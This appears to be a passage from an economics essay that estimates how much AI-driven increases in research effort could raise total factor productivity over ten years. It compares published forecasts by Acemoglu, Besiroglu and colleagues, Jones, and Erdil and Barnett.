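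*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release and is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI R&D. Companies could provide some of the missing evidence without revealing their methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

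The most important missing figure for economic growth is AI's effect on research productivity across the economy. Bloom and colleagues' method relies on data on research effort, which is usually measured by the number of people and the amount spent. If AI agents do a lot of research at low cost, these data will not include much of the increase in effort, and people's research will appear to have become more productive.

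AI's early effect on research is unlikely to be visible in TFP statistics. Suppose AI had raised research effort throughout the US economy by 10%. With a λ of 1 and no delay between research and its use, annual TFP growth would rise from 0.9% to 0.99%. Economists could not distinguish that change from ordinary variation, since it is smaller than the gap between growth in 2025 and the average since 1987. New ideas also take years to spread, which would delay the rise. Normal TFP growth today is therefore consistent with AI having no effect on research, or a moderate effect that has only just begun.

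## How much would including research change a ten-year forecast?

If AI raised research effort by 10% above its usual path, TFP would be about 0.9% higher after ten years, more than the 0.66% that Acemoglu estimates AI would add by making tasks cheaper. Doubling research effort would raise TFP by about 8%. Nobody has measured how much AI is raising research effort across the economy, so these figures assume a given rise and are not a forecast.

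### A ten-year illustration

Suppose TFP would grow by 1% a year without AI. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year to sustain that. AI then multiplies research effort by m, once, and effort goes on growing at 3.1% a year from its new level. The idea production equation gives

extra TFP after t years (in logarithms) = ln(m − (m − 1) × e^(−0.031t)) / 3.1

where 0.031 is β times the growth rate of 1%. For a doubling over ten years, e^(−0.31) is 0.733, so the expression in brackets is 1.267. Its logarithm is 0.236, and dividing by 3.1 gives 0.076, which is a rise in TFP of 7.9%.

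TFP growth first jumps to 2%, then falls to 1.6% by the tenth year. TFP eventually settles 25% above its old path, so the first ten years bring only about a third of that gain.

The ten-year gain would be smaller if firms started using each idea only five years after researchers found it, because TFP in the tenth year would then reflect just five years of extra research. It would also be smaller if researchers duplicated more of one another's work, so that λ was 0.5. Bloom and colleagues estimated only the ratio of λ to β, so β would then have to be 1.55 to keep that ratio the same.

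| Extra TFP after ten years | 10% more effort | Twice the effort | Ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 3.1 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 48% |
| Same, with a five-year delay | 0.5% | 4.4% | 31% |
| λ = 0.5, β = 1.55 | 0.5% | 3.8% | 19% |
| Same, with a five-year delay | 0.2% | 2.0% | 10% |
| Eventual gain in every case | 3% | 25% | 110% |

A ten-year forecast depends much less on β than on λ, the delay and the size of m, though β matters a great deal for long-run growth. If β were 1.67, as Ekerdt and Wu's correction for weaker researchers implies, and nothing else changed, doubling research effort would raise TFP by 8.9% instead of 7.9%. If ideas never got harder to find, the gain would be 10.5%.

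The effect also depends on when the extra effort arrives. If research effort rose gradually and reached twice its usual level only in the tenth year, TFP would be 3.9% higher by then, or 0.9% higher with a five-year delay.

To match Acemoglu's 0.66%, AI would have to raise research effort by about 8% immediately, or by 29% with both the delay and the lower λ. It is uncertain whether AI will do this. In the earlier example, where AI took over 10% of research tasks and the displaced researchers left, effort rose by only 5%, which would add about 0.4% to TFP in ten years. The DICE-AI model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* has a still smaller gain of 0.265% over a decade, which is what the illustration gives for a 3% rise in effort.

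The illustration takes m as given, so it leaves out the feedback loops in which higher output pays for more research or better AI speeds up AI R&D. It also covers only TFP, so GDP would rise by more.

Whether these gains look large depends on which task-based estimate they are compared with. Doubling research effort adds about ten times as much as Acemoglu's task-based estimate, but only slightly more than Aghion and Bunel's median of 6.8%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain of 20% over ten years without including any effect on research. It extrapolates from experiments in which workers used successively better language models to estimate an average productivity gain of 175% in affected tasks. Multiplying this by an exposure of 19.9% and a labour share of 57% gives the 20%.

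That calculation overstates the gain, because Acemoglu's formula uses the percentage cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. If workers produce 175% more per hour, labour cost per unit falls by 64%, and the gain is about 7%. The gain drops to 1.7% if firms find AI profitable in only 23% of exposed tasks, as Acemoglu assumes. A forecaster could still raise a low estimate substantially by updating its task-based inputs, even before including research.

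### Published estimates that include research

The BIS and World Bank economists cite *Machines of mind*, an essay by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023). It assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive at existing work and that cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy. By Hulten's theorem, this raises output by 18%, spread over ten years. Faster innovation adds another percentage point of growth a year. Combined with underlying productivity growth of 1.5% a year, these gains nearly double output in twenty years.

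In this scenario, innovation has added about 10% by the tenth year, and existing work has added 18%. Innovation doesn't overtake existing work until the seventeenth year. A ten-year forecast would therefore include all of the gain from existing work but miss most of the gain from innovation.

The essay does not derive the one-point figure, and its worked example supports a smaller one. In the example, cognitive workers become 20% more productive, so productivity growth rises by 20%, from 2% to 2.4%. Applying the same rule to the scenario's numbers, a 30% gain and 1.5% growth, adds 0.45 points a year, less than half what the scenario assumes. The essay also states that the extra 0.4 points would make the economy 5% larger after a decade, but compounding gives 4%.

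Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expect the faster growth to continue "in perpetuity", whereas in semi-endogenous theory it fades. This hardly matters over ten years. In the illustration, 20% more research effort raises TFP by 1.7%, compared with 2.0% if the extra growth never faded. A more important difference is that they count managers who bring new ideas into use as well as scientists who find them, so their figure is broader than an estimate of AI's effect on research.

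*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) starts from data on research. In its model, the number of scientists grows with the population, but computing equipment can grow as fast as the economy invests in it. If AI makes research depend more on computing, both research effort and TFP can grow faster.

"Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D" measures how heavily computer vision research relies on computing. It uses the computing cost and performance of 151 models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimates each team's skill from its members' publications. It calculates that a firm doing computer vision research should spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing. American universities spend about 6% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software. If research throughout the economy came to rely on computing as much as computer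 vision does, annual productivity growth would rise to between 2.1% and 2.4%, which is 1.7 to 2 times the average from 1948 to 2021.

If growth rose to those rates immediately, TFP would be 9% to 12% higher after ten years. But Besiroglu and colleagues calculate a long-run rate. Growth in the first decade could be slower, because laboratories need time to build up their computing equipment, or faster, if investment surges.

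The near-doubling also depends on assuming that ideas get harder to find fairly slowly, equivalent to a β of 0.5. With a β of 3.1 and a λ of 1, raising computing's share of research spending from 6% to a third would increase long-run growth by only about 10%. The long-run result is therefore much more sensitive to β than the ten-year illustration is.

Computer vision may not be representative of other fields, because it has plenty of labelled images. In protein research, each experimentally measured structure is expensive, and extra computing power is less useful when data are scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues expect companies to pay for more data where the results are valuable enough. This is plausible for industrial research, but collecting the data would add to the delay.

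Benjamin Jones gives bottlenecks a larger role in his newer calculations, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He often uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between research tasks, whereas Besiroglu and his co-authors found a value close to 1 between computing and scientists. The lower value matches the median that Ahmadpoor and Jones found across hundreds of fields, but their study compared people on research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

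Benjamin Jones assumes that non-labour inputs make up a third of research spending and calculates how much faster research would go if AI became infinitely good at certain tasks. The last column of the table uses each of his multiples as m in the illustration.

| What AI does perfectly | Initial speed of progress | TFP after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the work machines now do in research | 1.44 times | +3.6% |
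| All the work machines now do | 2.25 times | +9.7% |
| The same, plus 25% of researchers' tasks | 4 times | +21% |
| The same, plus 90% of researchers' tasks | 225 times | 3.8 times as high |

These are upper limits, since no AI system will be infinitely good at anything. The share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over has the greatest effect. With these inputs, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI does about half of those tasks, however capable it becomes. The smallest gain in the table is still five times Acemoglu's estimate.

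*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives much higher figures. It uses the same idea production equation, with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. Under its assumptions, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold for a century of technological progress to happen in ten years, and TFP would rise roughly 3.5-fold over the decade. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, and TFP ends up about 50 times as high.

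The paper acknowledges that experiments and equipment would limit this, and tests another equation in which extra effort helps much less as it accumulates. The same ten-million-fold increase then raises annual TFP growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, even though the equation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The choice of equation therefore matters a great deal for increases this far outside past experience. The paper's decade also starts only once AI matches human researchers, while an institution's ten-year forecast starts now and would include at most part of that period.

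### When can a forecaster leave research out?

A two-year baseline forecast can reasonably leave out research. If new ideas take five years to reach production, extra research done today cannot affect TFP before the forecast ends. Even with no delay, 10% more research effort would add only 0.2% over the two years.

In the illustration, a five-year delay roughly halves the ten-year gain. Only a delay of ten years or more would remove it, and history offers some support for delays that long. Cunningham, citing Aghion and Bunel, notes that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, and according to AI Frontiers, computers took 20 years to spread. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain that firms first have to invest in new skills and ways of working, which can temporarily lower measured productivity.

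But firms also need time to adopt AI tools, and economists still publish ten-year estimates of the gains from cheaper tasks. They make an assumption about adoption, such as Acemoglu's 23%, and could do the same for new ideas. They could also vary the delay by industry, since a better algorithm for planning delivery routes can reach users as a software update, whereas a drug may need seven years of testing.

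Uncertainty about λ, β and m is a reason to publish a range. Leaving research out assumes that m is exactly 1, which is no better supported than assuming a small increase. Acemoglu's inputs are uncertain too, and he deals with this by trying alternatives.

A stronger defence is the earlier argument that the past trend already includes gains from new research tools. The illustration allows for this by counting only research effort beyond its usual growth, a doubling about every 22 years.

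Some of AI's contribution would therefore go into keeping growth at 1%. Suppose research effort without AI grew by only 1% a year from now on, because fewer people were becoming researchers. After ten years, TFP would be about 0.9% lower than on its past trend. If AI made up the shortfall, TFP would be about 0.9% higher than without AI, but no higher than a forecast based on the past trend.

The evidence that AI is speeding up research is thin, which justifies a small central estimate. AI Frontiers reports no obvious change in American patents per researcher and no shortening of drug approval times. Many forecasters would conclude that the most likely effect over ten years is close to zero.

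A range has to include less likely outcomes, though, which can affect the average. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that AI adds nothing to the usual path of research effort, a 20% chance that it adds 10% and a 10% chance that it doubles it. The most likely gain in TFP is zero, but the average gain is about 1.0% with no delay and 0.5% with a five-year delay. Most of that average comes from the 10% chance of a doubling. An institution that publishes only its central estimate could reasonably show no research effect, but an institution that publishes a range to help governments plan for risks would have to include the effect.

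### Is research where AI adds the most?

In Epoch AI's 2025 article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will contribute mainly by doing ordinary work. They dispute the emphasis that the heads of leading AI companies place on scientific discovery.

Formal R&D accounts for only a small part of past growth in American labour productivity, which rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.8 percentage points of that growth. Privately funded R&D accounted for 0.2 points, and adding public R&D brings the total to an estimated 0.4, or half of TFP growth. The rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. If only half of TFP growth responds to research effort, the ten-year gain from doubling that effort falls from 7.9% to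 about 4%.

A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Even if research caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a 1% increase in R&D would eventually raise output by about 0.3%. In the illustration, only about a quarter of that effect arrives within ten years when the increase is small, so the comparison favours ordinary work even more in a ten-year forecast.

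But a 1% increase in all labour takes far more workers than a 1% increase in research labour. Erdil and Barnett say that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. If all labour has five times the effect but costs 20 times as much, a dollar's worth of extra labour eventually adds about four times as much in research as it does across the whole economy. The true advantage is smaller, since part of the R&D effect comes from equipment. So while AI workers are scarce, society might gain more by using them in research. Once they are plentiful enough to do most jobs, the larger total effect of ordinary work matters more.

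Companies may use AI for research less than would be best for society, because most of the benefit of their research goes to others. This supports Erdil and Barnett's prediction that companies will mainly use AI for other work, though it also means AI companies' revenue would understate the value of AI research.

They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that just six of 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists need only abstract reasoning. Many of the others involve handling samples, using equipment or directing long studies. They expect that by the time AI can do all of this, it will have taken over much of the ordinary work in the economy.

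*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect AI R&D to be an exception. AI researchers earn high salaries, so replacing them would be worthwhile even if AI were expensive to run. Few regulations restrict their work. An occasional brilliant idea can also make up for many failures in their field, while a surgeon has to be reliable every time. The reply adds that AI could automate research on chips as well as software, a feedback loop that Erdil and Barnett do not discuss. These are good reasons to expect AI R&D to change early, but weaker reasons to expect the same of medicine or manufacturing, where research needs more physical work.

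Software libraries, AI coding tools and labour-saving laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating science, which also supports Erdil and Barnett's argument. A commenter on the forum objected that AI coding tools had become good only recently and that many organisations had yet to adopt them. The objection was fair in 2025, but it is weaker now that AI does most of the coding at Anthropic without a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress.

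A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* replied that many of these bottlenecks are human limits. People need decades to become scientists, can think hard for only a few hours a day, and must understand each new idea and put it to use. AI that removed those limits could have a much larger effect than earlier tools. The argument is sound for AI that can replace researchers entirely, but it is little help in forecasting the years before such AI exists.

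In the same discussion, one of the authors said he was not dismissing technological progress. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and workers outside R&D, so automating ordinary work would speed it up too. GATE, which Erdil and Barnett helped build, also gets its fast growth from broad automation.

Their article gives little support to forecasts that leave research out. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all R&D, and used only for that, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They rank research below ordinary work because they expect AI to do most jobs, which would add far more to growth than any of the institutions forecast. A forecaster who gives research a small share for their reasons would also have to forecast much more growth overall.
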